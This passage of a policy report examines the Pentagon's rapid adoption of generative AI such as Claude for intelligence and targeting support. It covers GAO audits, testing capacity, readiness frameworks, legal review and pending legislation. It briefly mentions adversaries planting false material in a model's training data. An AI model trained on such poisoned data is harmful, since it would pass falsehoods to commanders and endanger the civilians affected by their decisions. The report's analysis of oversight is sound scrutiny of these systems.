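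Anthropic draws its line at formal human approval. Amodei told Bloomberg in June 2026 that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike on the school in Minab, but that if it had, the use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines. He was right about the terms, since people approved the target. But a hurried approval satisfies those terms as well as a careful one does, so complying with them does not show that the system is safe to use.

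A company official reportedly worried that nobody had ever validated the technology for targeting lists. The remark is second-hand, and the official may not have known about classified tests. The Pentagon evaluates each new Claude model, but Lin's order describes those tests as comparisons of the model's answers with human ones, without mentioning targeting. Such tests could reveal that a model often mislabels buildings, but they would not address Khlaaf's objection because they do not test the human reviewer. Testing the reviewer would require giving officers a realistic list containing known errors, allowing them the time they would have in war, and counting how many errors they approved.

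Until someone has done that, Anthropic's position on decision support depends on an assumption about reviewers whose work the company cannot see. The assumption is reasonable for an analyst who reads the three intercepts behind a report, but much weaker for one who reviews a ranked list of a thousand targets on the first day of a war.

### What a developer knows and what it cannot see

Anthropic trains Claude, tests it and studies how it fails, so its doubts deserve attention. Refusing was also expensive, and a company that only wanted to sell more software would probably have signed. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and Hegseth had threatened the company with the supply chain designation two days before Amodei published his statement. Military Times reports Anthropic's claim that the designation has since cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

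But although a costly statement shows that a company is sincere, the company may still be wrong. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in a reputation for caution, which may attract customers and staff. The dispute did not keep investors away. When the company listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, the largest sum from any stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This does not show whether the refusal helped or hurt the sale.

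The company's reasons were also mixed. It told Lin's court that giving up its limits would contradict its deeply held values and erode its founding purpose. Those values may be well founded, but they don't show how well Claude performs, and a company that holds them might have refused even if Claude had done well in tests. Amodei's offer of joint research suggests otherwise, at least for weapons, because it implies that better results could change his mind.

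Anthropic knows much less about Claude's performance in war. It cannot see the military's prompts or the risk scores that Claude Gov records, and it does not run the Pentagon's evaluations. It told the court that its government customers had given only positive feedback, apart from the dispute over usage limits. That feedback is weak evidence of accuracy, because an analyst who never learns that a report was wrong has no reason to complain about it. The officials who briefly believed the report about the Chinese ship, for example, would have had no complaint until someone checked the evidence.

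This makes Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons more credible than its comfort with decision support. A developer can have good reason to doubt a model for a very demanding task after seeing it fail at easier ones. But to know that a model is fit for a task, the developer needs results from that task, with real users and real data, and Anthropic had no access to such results for targeting. It was also earning money from the uses it approved of, and its warning put that money at risk.

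By the same standard, OpenAI's decision to shelve a product after its own tests is better evidence than Altman's assurances about a contract. Warnings also go out of date. Amodei wrote about the systems of February 2026, and developers replace their models every few months. He gave no error rate or threshold, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a newer model would satisfy him.

The Pentagon, by contrast, can see how its staff use the models and, eventually, some of what happened to the targets, but it cannot see how a developer trained the models. It also has its own interest in reporting success. In joint research, Anthropic could have told the Pentagon where Claude tends to fail, and the Pentagon could have tested those weaknesses on classified data. Now that Anthropic is shut out, the Pentagon would have to do that work with companies that have already agreed to "all lawful uses"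 and so have less bargaining power if the tests go badly.

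## The Pentagon's strategy of rapid adoption and the audits of it

Developers cannot see how their models perform in war, so the Pentagon is mainly responsible for finding out. Its January 2026 AI strategy sets deadlines for putting new models into use and treats some existing checks as obstacles. Later that year, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that two of the offices responsible for such checks had lost staff or never filled their posts.

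### What the January memo orders

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the strategy on 9 January 2026 and gave a speech about it three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The strategy is a six-page memo from the Department of War (2026) with a classified annex. Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and asks his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

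Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers for the military to get their latest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying models. The order does not distinguish between models used to draft memos and those used to summarise target files.

The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are the Pentagon's own rules rather than legal obligations. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which "blockers" must go. He seems to count testing itself as a blocker, because the same sentence goes on to mention other policies that inhibit rapid fielding, though he could mean only whatever slows testers down. In his speech he called such barriers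 "operational risks" and promised to blow them up, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

The board could waive an internal rule on how to check a chatbot. Under the memo's wording, it might also be able to waive parts of Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, which is Pentagon policy, not a statute. It cannot waive the law of war or the tests that Congress requires for major weapons. Public accounts of the board do not list the rules it has waived.

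Seven priority projects, each with one accountable leader, are meant to set the pace of adoption. Swarm Forge tries out new ways of fighting with and against AI, and Ender's Foundry improves simulations. Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out several steps on their own, to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours. Project Grant concerns deterrence, but its description is too vague to summarise. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are mainly for office work.

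Project leaders report every month on how quickly they deploy their systems. The AI office also measures how much people use the systems and how they affect missions, and future funding depends mainly on those two measures. The memo sets no target for accuracy and does not mention hallucination, though the classified annex might. This monthly reporting on speed gives leaders a reason to postpone tests that could reveal problems.

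### Thirty days for a test

A sensible argument supports the 30-day target. Error rates have been falling so quickly that an office still using last year's model makes many mistakes that a newer one would avoid. A month is also long enough for a useful test if there are enough testers and they have prepared the tasks in advance.

Suppose they want to show that a model makes serious errors on fewer than 1% of tasks of one kind. If its true error rate is e, the chance that it completes n randomly chosen tasks without an error is

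(1 − e)ⁿ

If a system's true error rate is 1%, the chance that it completes 299 tasks without an error is just under 5%. Completing 299 tasks without an error would therefore be good evidence that the true rate is under 1%. If checking each answer takes half an hour, the test needs about 150 hours of work, or four people for a week. To show that the rate is under 0.1%, testers would need 2,995 tasks without an error, which would take about 1,500 hours to check, or nine people for a month.

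These figures cover one model and one kind of task. The Pentagon cleared seven companies for its classified networks in May. If each released a new model every three months, one would arrive about every 13 days, and testers would usually be testing two or three at once. The people who review the model's output would also need their own test. A well-staffed office could meet the deadline for a few important uses, but a small one would have to skip most of the work.

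Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushing the evaluation defeats its purpose, because if nobody has established how a model fails, officers learn to distrust it and work around it. The experiments on automation bias suggest that officers could also trust it too much. On 5 June President Trump signed a memorandum that again required the deployment of new models within a month. One of its four pillars was assurance, which means ensuring that systems are reliable and controllable, but according to Kane and Chaudhry it assigned no office or money to this work.

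The simplest way to meet the deadline and still test new models would be to stagger their uses. Staff could start using a new model for drafting within 30 days, but could use it for intelligence or targeting only after it had passed tests for those tasks.

### A new meaning for "responsible AI"

"Responsible AI" was the Pentagon's term for its effort to make AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea from a set of ethical principles in 2020 to six tenets in 2021 and a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. The effort was already partly meant to speed adoption, since officials expected people to adopt AI sooner if they trusted it.

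In his memo, Hegseth kept the phrase but promised "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". He required models to be free of ideological "tuning" that interferes with objectively truthful answers, and of suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over such restrictions. He gave the AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity.

A benchmark for truthful answers could have helped reduce hallucination, but the memo attributes untruthfulness to ideology. A model with no political slant can still invent a ship's cargo, and removing a supplier's restrictions does not make a model more accurate.

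The memo does not repeal the older tenets, and GAO still used them as its standard in October. But they have little force. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo, not a formal department instruction (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Hegseth has also told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his strategy.

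The AI office, which is in charge of responsible AI, used to report to the deputy secretary. Since August 2025 it has reported to Michael, whose board can waive the rules the office is supposed to promote.

### GenAI.mil and its users

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In August 2026, the Pentagon announced that it had added Grok and ChatGPT (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Michael had said in March that the makers of both models accepted his terms, so adding them took about five months, which is slow for a department that wants new models in 30 days.

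Counts of the platform's users disagree. On 22 September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, said that 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million staff had used it and that about 500,000 seemed to use it nearly every day. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, had reported the same total at the start of July. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher figure two days after Mazol spoke, so Mazol may have been repeating the summer's number. In June, Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users. That figure is hard to reconcile with Mazol's 500,000 and probably counts everyone who had ever used the platform.

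Mazol's figure of half a million regular users is the best basis for estimating how many errors the platform could produce. If each user asked ten questions a day and 1% of the answers contained a serious falsehood, the platform would produce 50,000 false answers a day. Most would do little harm, but no central office could look for the harmful ones.

For now GenAI.mil runs on a network for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret material such as personnel files and some technical data. Mazol said the Pentagon would also put frontier models on its secret and top secret networks and into its most restricted programmes. Staff who are used to a chatbot for office work will then have a similar one on the networks that hold their intelligence files.

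Even on the unclassified network, an AI model's answer can be more sensitive than the documents it is based on. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A model with access to maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans could work out which units would be least ready to fight in the next 60 days, although no single document contained that assessment.

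In its launch announcement, the Pentagon claimed that connecting Gemini to Google Search greatly reduced the risk of hallucination, and offered all staff free training. The claim has some basis, but models with web search still made many errors in the HalluHard test, and users who hear only about the reduction may check answers less. Press accounts of the platform's growth report how many users it has and how many agents they have built (100,000 by April), but not its error rates. They do not mention any warning beside answers or any duty to check them.

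Officials have encouraged people to use GenAI.mil widely. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) quotes the advice "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can". Members of Congress rely on such reports to supervise the Pentagon and often cannot see the records behind them.

### Rivals and disarmament

Annett and Giordano write in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael believes the Pentagon has historically used AI too little. Behind this belief is a fear that other armed forces will get ahead. Graham reported that when the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, was asked about calls to slow AI development, he replied that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

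The fear is reasonable, because if an enemy plans its operations in hours and American staffs take days, the Americans may lose battles they could have won. But Stanley was answering people who want to slow AI development in general. Requiring a month of tests before the military uses a model on target lists would not amount to disarmament.

The public evidence on China also shows mostly small, short experiments and gives little indication of what works. An enemy that fields an unreliable model may gain nothing from it. Hegseth claims in his memo that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI. A country with a lead has time for some testing, although supporters of the strategy would answer that the United States leads because it moved quickly.

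Kane and Chaudhry do not oppose rapid adoption, and they think the Pentagon should have removed many of the barriers long before it did. They argue that the competition depends more on how broadly an armed force can use a technology than on who fields the newest version first. Broad use requires trained people and evaluated models, so in their view weak testing slows adoption.

### What a delay costs

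Delays in supplying equipment can kill troops. In February 2005 American marines in Iraq urgently asked for armoured vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, but the Pentagon did not make them a top priority until 2007. Hegseth had this kind of failure in mind when he said in November 2025 that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) quotes the remark.

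The comparison can be made explicit. Suppose that a tool would save b lives a day and that testing delays it by D days. The test has a probability q of finding a fault that would otherwise kill H people. On average, testing saves more lives than the delay costs when

q × H > b × D

In a hypothetical case, testing a tool delays its use by 30 days and might find a fault that would kill 150 people. If the tool saves one life every ten days, three people die because of the delay, and the test is worth it if it has more than a 2% chance of finding the fault. If the tool saves a life every day, 30 people die and the chance has to exceed 20%. The Pentagon has not published real numbers for this calculation.

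Weighing the harm from delay against the harm from errors favours speed for a tool that warns a base of incoming drones, and testing for one that helps choose which buildings to bomb. It gives little reason to rush software for drafting memos, where a delay wastes time but leads to hardly any deaths.

The armoured vehicles also show that testing need not cause delay. The Pentagon spent two years deciding whether to buy them, but once the programme had priority, testers set off explosives under sample vehicles while factories built more. However, a false sentence in an intelligence report is harder to see than a fault in a vehicle's hull, so fielding a language model while testing it requires a way to find out when it has been wrong.

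### Learning from use

Supporters of rapid fielding are right that laboratories cannot reproduce tired staff, patchy data or an enemy. In his memo, Hegseth promises continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years". A GAO report also urged the Pentagon to test weapons in repeated rounds and to involve users throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

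Learning from use works only if users notice the errors. They would soon notice a program that crashes, but the chatbot experiments and the ship report suggest that they would miss many false statements.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reported that the Pentagon and three other agencies did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI. Officials said their policies did not require it, and the Pentagon agreed to change its policy. These lessons concern matters such as contract terms and testing requirements, so the finding does not show that nobody records chatbots' mistakes.

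The 30-day target is also a problem because lessons about one model may not apply to the next. After three months with a model, an analyst may have learnt that it confuses ships with similar names, but its replacement may mix up dates instead. If models change as often as Hegseth wants, users will spend much of their time with models whose weaknesses they have not yet discovered. Running the same test tasks on every new version would reduce this problem and would not take long.

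The priority projects were supposed to supply evidence that learning by doing works. Hegseth's memo required each project to give a first demonstration by users within six months, by 9 July 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in an August commentary that the Pentagon had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status. Demonstrations may have taken place in secret, and GenAI.mil, one of the seven projects, was plainly in use. But without published demonstrations, outsiders cannot tell whether the strategy has produced better tools or has only increased the number of users.

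### Time saved on low-risk work

The most believable benefit is saving staff time on routine tasks. At a conference on 6 November, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, said that an agent his team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. Another had cut the time needed to write a short incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, MeriTalk reported.

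These are the developer's own figures, and they don't include an error count. But the savings are large enough to leave time for careful checking. If a person spent five minutes checking each incident report, the task would still take less than a third of the original time. A team could spend 20 hours checking the cyber work and still save 65 hours.

Attendees at the same conference heard about a chatbot that helps army recruiters work out which waiver an applicant needs. This is a good use of an imperfect model because the chatbot draws on a curated set of approved documents, so recruiters know where to check an answer they doubt, and a mistake will usually do no more than delay an application.

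Low-risk work can become riskier without anyone deciding that it should, as happened when the analyst used AI to format the ship report. The time language models save on paperwork is a strong argument for using them there, but the Pentagon has published little evidence that they also save time on analysis or targeting once the time spent checking their output is counted.

### Ten projects under audit

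GAO published its review of responsible AI on 14 October 2026. It surveyed ten Pentagon components, such as military services and agencies, and asked each about one AI project, or "use case". The table combines the survey results reported by KJZZ with Military Times's summary of GAO's findings on the 2022 plan and the office behind it.

| What GAO counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Use cases in which officials had identified risks in operational use | 6 of 10 |
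| Use cases with requirements not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 of 10 |
| Use cases whose officials did not know if anyone would monitor the system continuously after fielding | 3 of 10 |
| Planned responsible AI efforts still incomplete in April 2026 | 29 of 64 |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division in February 2026 | 3 of 10 |

Not all of the ten projects use generative AI. GAO mentions both automatic target recognition, which usually means image recognition, and AI agents, which now mostly run on language models. The Pentagon had reported 378 use cases by February, so ten selected ones cannot show how common the problems are. Some of the ten were at an early stage. Most of the officials said they had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets.

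The six teams that had identified risks may be among the better ones, because every system used in war carries risks and a team that has found none may not have looked. The number is not a measure of whether the six did anything about those risks.

Testers check a system against its requirements, the written statements of what it must do. If the requirements leave out reliability, a system can pass every test without anyone measuring how often it is wrong. But a team could follow the tenets without writing them into its requirements, so the four misaligned projects are not necessarily unsafe.

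The most worrying answers for generative AI came from the three officials who did not know about monitoring, because a supplier may replace the model behind a system several times a year. A check before fielding then applies to a model that is no longer in use. Those officials may not have been in charge of monitoring, or their projects may have been too new to have a plan. But if the person who answers an auditor's questions about a system does not know who will monitor it, its users probably do not know where to report an error.

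Some of this predates Hegseth's strategy. The 64 efforts date from 2022, and the Pentagon authorised the division's ten posts in 2023. The council in which components discuss responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024, before he took office, and resumed in August 2025. Officials told GAO that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. Four components said that during the gap they had run into problems that closer collaboration could have eased.

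The Responsible AI Division gives guidance but does not test every system itself. The components are supposed to apply the guidance and do the remaining testing. The division's three people cannot give much help to hundreds of projects. Officials told GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would make it easier to apply them.

The Pentagon agreed with GAO's two recommendations, to give the council a formal charter and to deal with the division's staffing. But its officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the empty posts while the AI office was being reorganised. Neither change had happened by 22 October, only eight days after publication, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would act. An older GAO recommendation, that the Pentagon should work out who belongs to its AI workforce, was also still open. The Pentagon had planned to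 label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money to finish.

GAO argued that filling the posts would help the Pentagon adopt AI faster, and it did not ask the department to slow down. The Pentagon had itself argued in 2022 that responsible AI would speed adoption. Owen Daniels of CSET told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI".

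### Fewer people to test weapons

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether new weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that the law did not require. GAO examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing*, published on 30 June 2026.

According to Military Times, Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended the office's contractor support within seven days. Staffing had risen to 45 posts by September 2025. The office oversaw 173 programmes in fiscal year 2025, down from 265 in 2024, but the load still rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost four, not counting the work contractors used to do.

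Some programmes left the list for good reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Others left because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO's conclusion that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". GAO identified a risk but did not report any weapon that had reached troops with a hidden fault because of the cuts.

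The audit covers all kinds of weapons, and this office might never have overseen a general chatbot anyway, but two details are relevant to AI. The reorganisation abolished the directorate that dealt with emerging technologies, although it also created a new cyber unit. And in February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track route for buying new equipment. Its staff warned GAO that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive those tests, but a fast-track programme may avoid them without a waiver.

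Hegseth defended the cuts, saying they would save $300 million a year and make the forces more lethal and efficient. Congress gave the office 60 days from the enactment of a 2026 spending law to report on how the reorganisation had affected its testing, but it had not done so by May. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload, according to GAO.

*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, August 2026) reported that the office had put its annual reports, including old ones, behind a login for holders of Pentagon access cards, although the law requires it to publish them online. A Pentagon official explained that adversaries could use AI to build a detailed picture of American weaknesses from the reports. Critics called the restriction part of a wider effort to escape oversight.

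The official's worry is partly justified, for the same reason as Lee's example of a model that infers which units are unready. But the older reports had been public for years, and any serious adversary could have copied them, so hiding them now mostly keeps them from American taxpayers, journalists and outside researchers. The Pentagon could withhold technical details and still publish whether a system passed its tests, how many it faced and who ran them.

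## Proposed tests of which uses are ready

The Pentagon's testers need a standard to test against. For weapons, the usual standard is the technology readiness level, a scale from 1 to 9 that NASA devised and the Pentagon later adopted. Critics often call generative AI "immature", a word that has a fairly precise meaning on this scale.

At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. A prototype reaches level 6 when it works in conditions like those of its intended use, and level 7 when it works in the real conditions, such as aboard an aircraft in flight. At level 9, the finished system has succeeded in actual missions. A technology is immature if a programme depends on it before it has reached the level the next step requires.

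### The case for mature technology first

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) recommends that the Pentagon require mature technology at the start of programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast buying route on which programmes should finish within five years. Of 40 programmes that entered this route between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. Nine that started with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them. GAO wants the Pentagon to develop such technologies separately until they are ready, and the Pentagon agreed.

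GAO's main concern is speed, because immature technology delays the weapons that depend on it. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

This argument applies only partly to language models. An engine that isn't ready won't run properly, so its programme falls behind. But a language model produces fluent reports from its first day, even if it isn't ready for intelligence work, so its programme can meet every deadline and still field a tool that is often wrong.

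### Why one number can't rate a chatbot

Wood and colleagues want people to argue about particular systems and uses instead of "AI" in general. They quote the military analyst Paul Scharre, who compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, not to railways or aeroplanes. Nobody could give electricity a single readiness level, because a lamp and a pacemaker need different tests. Similarly, one model could deserve level 9 for summarising a newsletter and level 4 for proposing targets.

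American planners used Claude in a real war, but that puts it at level 9 only on a loose reading. Level 9 requires success in the mission, and nobody has published a count of how often Claude's contributions were right.

A rating would also go out of date quickly, because the Pentagon wants each new model within 30 days of its release, whereas an engine stays the same until someone modifies it. Each kind of task would need its own test, because the typical failures differ. A summary may leave something out, an intelligence report may join two facts that don't belong together, and a target file may carry the wrong label. If seven suppliers each released four models a year, and the Pentagon used every model for ten kinds of task, testers would have to issue 280 ratings a year.

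A December 2025 GAO report distinguishes developmental testing, which examines a system's design and capabilities before production, from operational testing, which examines whether the system works in realistic conditions. Benchmark scores are closer to developmental evidence. Operational evidence would have to come from officers working under wartime deadlines, and no armed force has published any.

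### CSET's questions for commanders

Researchers at CSET have written questions for commanders deciding whether to use a decision support system. The questions cover the system's scope, its data and how people work with it.

A system with a clear scope is easier to test. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a tool that works out which areas a sniper could see from a given spot. They contrast it with chatbots advertised as able to identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. A commander should also ask whether conditions have changed since the system was trained. A program that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston might fail in Germany, where the landscape looks different.

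The questions about data concern whether the training examples can support the system's conclusions. Meteorologists have vast amounts of data and understand the physics of weather, yet their forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Someone who wants to predict uprisings has at most a few hundred past cases, and military data is even scarcer when an enemy hides its forces.

On human-machine interaction, CSET wants commanders to judge the person and the software as one system. For example, wording a prediction as "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" can encourage people to believe it. Probasco and colleagues prefer a statement that unrest followed in 90% of the cases where analysts saw the same signs. A reader can then ask how many cases there were, because 9 out of 10 is much weaker evidence than 90 out of 100.

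These researchers would let armed forces use each language model only for a defined set of tested tasks. Commanders would authorise a system for a particular time, place and purpose, much as they do with rules of engagement, and could withdraw permission when conditions changed. CSET also recommends that units appoint a responsible AI officer to record and report failures.

The framework's weakness is that it has no pass mark. A commander who badly wants a tool can answer every question generously, and may know very little about how the supplier trained the model. The framework is most useful for finding which tests are missing.

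### Accept, avoid or reduce

Boulanin directs the AI programme at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), he calls generative AI "immature and brittle". He is also concerned about its use in decision support for targeting.

He sorts the risks by their cause. Accidents happen when a system performs badly or people use it wrongly, as when a weapon misinterprets a spoken order and enters territory its commander meant to avoid. Adversaries can cause harm by planting false material in a model's training data. Structural risks can arise even when everything works, because faster operations leave commanders less time to think and make it harder to say who is responsible for a mistake.

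A government can accept these risks, avoid them by not using the technology, or reduce them. Boulanin rules out accepting them. He thinks one could reasonably argue for avoiding the technology until researchers can properly evaluate the models' reliability, but he expects the United States, China and Russia to refuse, partly because none would trust the others to keep a promise not to use it. He therefore concentrates on reducing the risks.

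His measures include testing systems in the expected conditions of use and limiting the types of target, the area and the duration of an operation. He also wants legal reviews, trained operators and a way to report incidents. For AI in particular, he adds that each system should have a well-defined use and that armed forces should repeat the validation process after every significant update. The Pentagon's 30-day target makes repeated validation burdensome.

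Boulanin may dismiss avoidance too quickly. A worldwide pause would need trust between rivals, but one armed force can keep language models out of one task on its own. One of his own measures, that states should not use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and control, is also close to avoidance, because he says robust methods for evaluating these models' reliability are lacking.

He expected strict safety standards to keep generative AI out of weapon systems in the near term, while armed forces adopted it for maintenance, logistics and intelligence analysis. But ten months later, American planners were using Claude inside their targeting software. He did warn that some states might adopt the technology too early. The false report about the Chinese ship suggests that intelligence analysis should not be grouped with maintenance.

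### Legal review under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, states must determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. This duty applies when they study, develop, buy or adopt one. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol, although Pentagon policy requires legal reviews of new weapons. The article prescribes no procedure for the review, and states don't have to publish the results.

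Lawyers disagree about whether software that suggests where to send a missile is a "means or method of warfare". The argument for including software is strong when it helps decide what a force attacks, and weak when it summarises newsletters.

Boulanin cites a 2021 study from his institute that set three conditions for using autonomous weapons lawfully. People must be able to foresee whether a weapon's effects would break the law, operate it within the rules, and trace what happened back to whoever was responsible. Language models make all three conditions harder to meet, because even their developers often can't explain a particular output.

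A legal review cannot replace testing, because lawyers need to know how often a system errs before they can foresee its effects. The law also sets no maximum error rate. If 5% of a model's target nominations were false, lawyers might still approve it on condition that staff verify every target, but the staff might not have time to do so. A useful review would therefore cover the whole procedure, including the time allowed for each file and the evidence that reviewers must see.

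### Where Directive 3000.09 stops

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 has some of the strictest American rules on autonomy in weapons. Its 2023 version requires realistic tests against enemies who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from its operator. If its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must evaluate it again.

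Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. Emil Michael, who runs the Barrier Removal Board, is one of the officials who approve development. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not cover systems that aren't weapons. A missile that attacks only targets a person has chosen counts as semi-autonomous, and the software that suggested the target falls outside the rules. If an officer approves a name on a machine's list after five seconds, the target still counts as selected by a human. The directive's strictest requirements therefore don't apply to how American planners used Claude in Iran.

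Michael told senators on 19 May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. President Trump's memorandum of 5 June ordered an update within 90 days, as Oyer and O’Shaughnessy (2026) reported for Small Wars Journal, so the 2023 version may already have been replaced.

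International talks have a similar gap. The UN negotiations in Geneva concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so they mostly leave out decision support. At a summit in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed broader principles on military AI, including testing and risk assessment, but the United States and China did not.

### What Congress has passed and what it has not

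The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which is law, deals with testing mostly by creating committees. Section 1533 assigns a cross-Pentagon team to set up assessments of AI models, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that lobbied for it. Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law gives it no staff or budget of its own. Another section requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives Directive 3000.09.

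The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for fiscal 2027 goes much further. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and shut it down, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The draft would also create a repository of failures and near misses and bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

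The records would be especially useful because investigators could learn from them what a language model contributed to a strike. But the draft assigns much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office. That office has lost most of its staff, and the Pentagon proposes to cut its budget by two-thirds.

Clark, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Congress's proposals would govern decision-support systems like those used to plan strikes in Iran (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). That would close the directive's largest gap. The Senate text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that sorts systems into two levels of risk and requires more human oversight at the higher one, according to Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026). The bill also directs the Pentagon to use AI as fully as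 practicable.

Good oversight is harder to define. The Senate draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though it adds some detail. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) objects that the directive leaves the phrase undefined. The group wants a person to approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This standard is better because an inspector could at least measure the time.

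The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that it would set up a programme for reporting AI incidents. The committee's draft also included a framework for deploying new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027*. Americans for Responsible Innovation says the House version lacks the Senate's requirements for human oversight.

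Neither version had become law by mid-November. The Senate had not taken up its bill since a vote to begin debate failed on 14 July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) notes that both bills expire if Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027. Democrats would then start again with control of both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Keeping language models out of targeting

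Some critics think language models are not fit for targeting today under any conditions. In a 2024 paper that Boulanin cites, Heidy Khlaaf and two colleagues concluded that it may be necessary to keep military AI systems separate from commercial general-purpose models. They were mainly concerned about security, because such models give attackers new ways into military systems and are trained on personal data that an enemy could also exploit.

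A ban has practical advantages. It doesn't depend on commanders judging their own tools, and it works even if tired reviewers approve everything. It also puts the burden of proof on those who want to use the model.

It is hard to decide where targeting begins. If a rule barred models only from nominating targets, they could still summarise the files behind the nominations. A ban on any use connected with targeting would prevent that, but it would also forbid using a model to search for evidence that a proposed target is a school.

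Supporters of a ban also have to compare the model with current practice, in which people and older software choose the targets. According to *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), on the summary site Congress.wiki, the bill that Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026 would require that an AI system's error rate not exceed the documented human rate. The site's criticism is that this standard is hard to validate and could permit a dangerous system if people also perform badly.

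The statistics support the first objection. Suppose that analysts make a serious error in 2% of reports without a model and in 1% with one. For an 80% chance of confirming a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group must produce roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is about 2,300 reports, and someone must know the right answer for each. If the rates were 10% and 5%, about 430 reports per group would be enough. An armed force could assemble such a set from old cases, but a small team could not do it within 30 days.

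### Three uses compared

The table applies the same practical questions to three tasks. The answers are judgements based on the public evidence, which is thin for the last two tasks.

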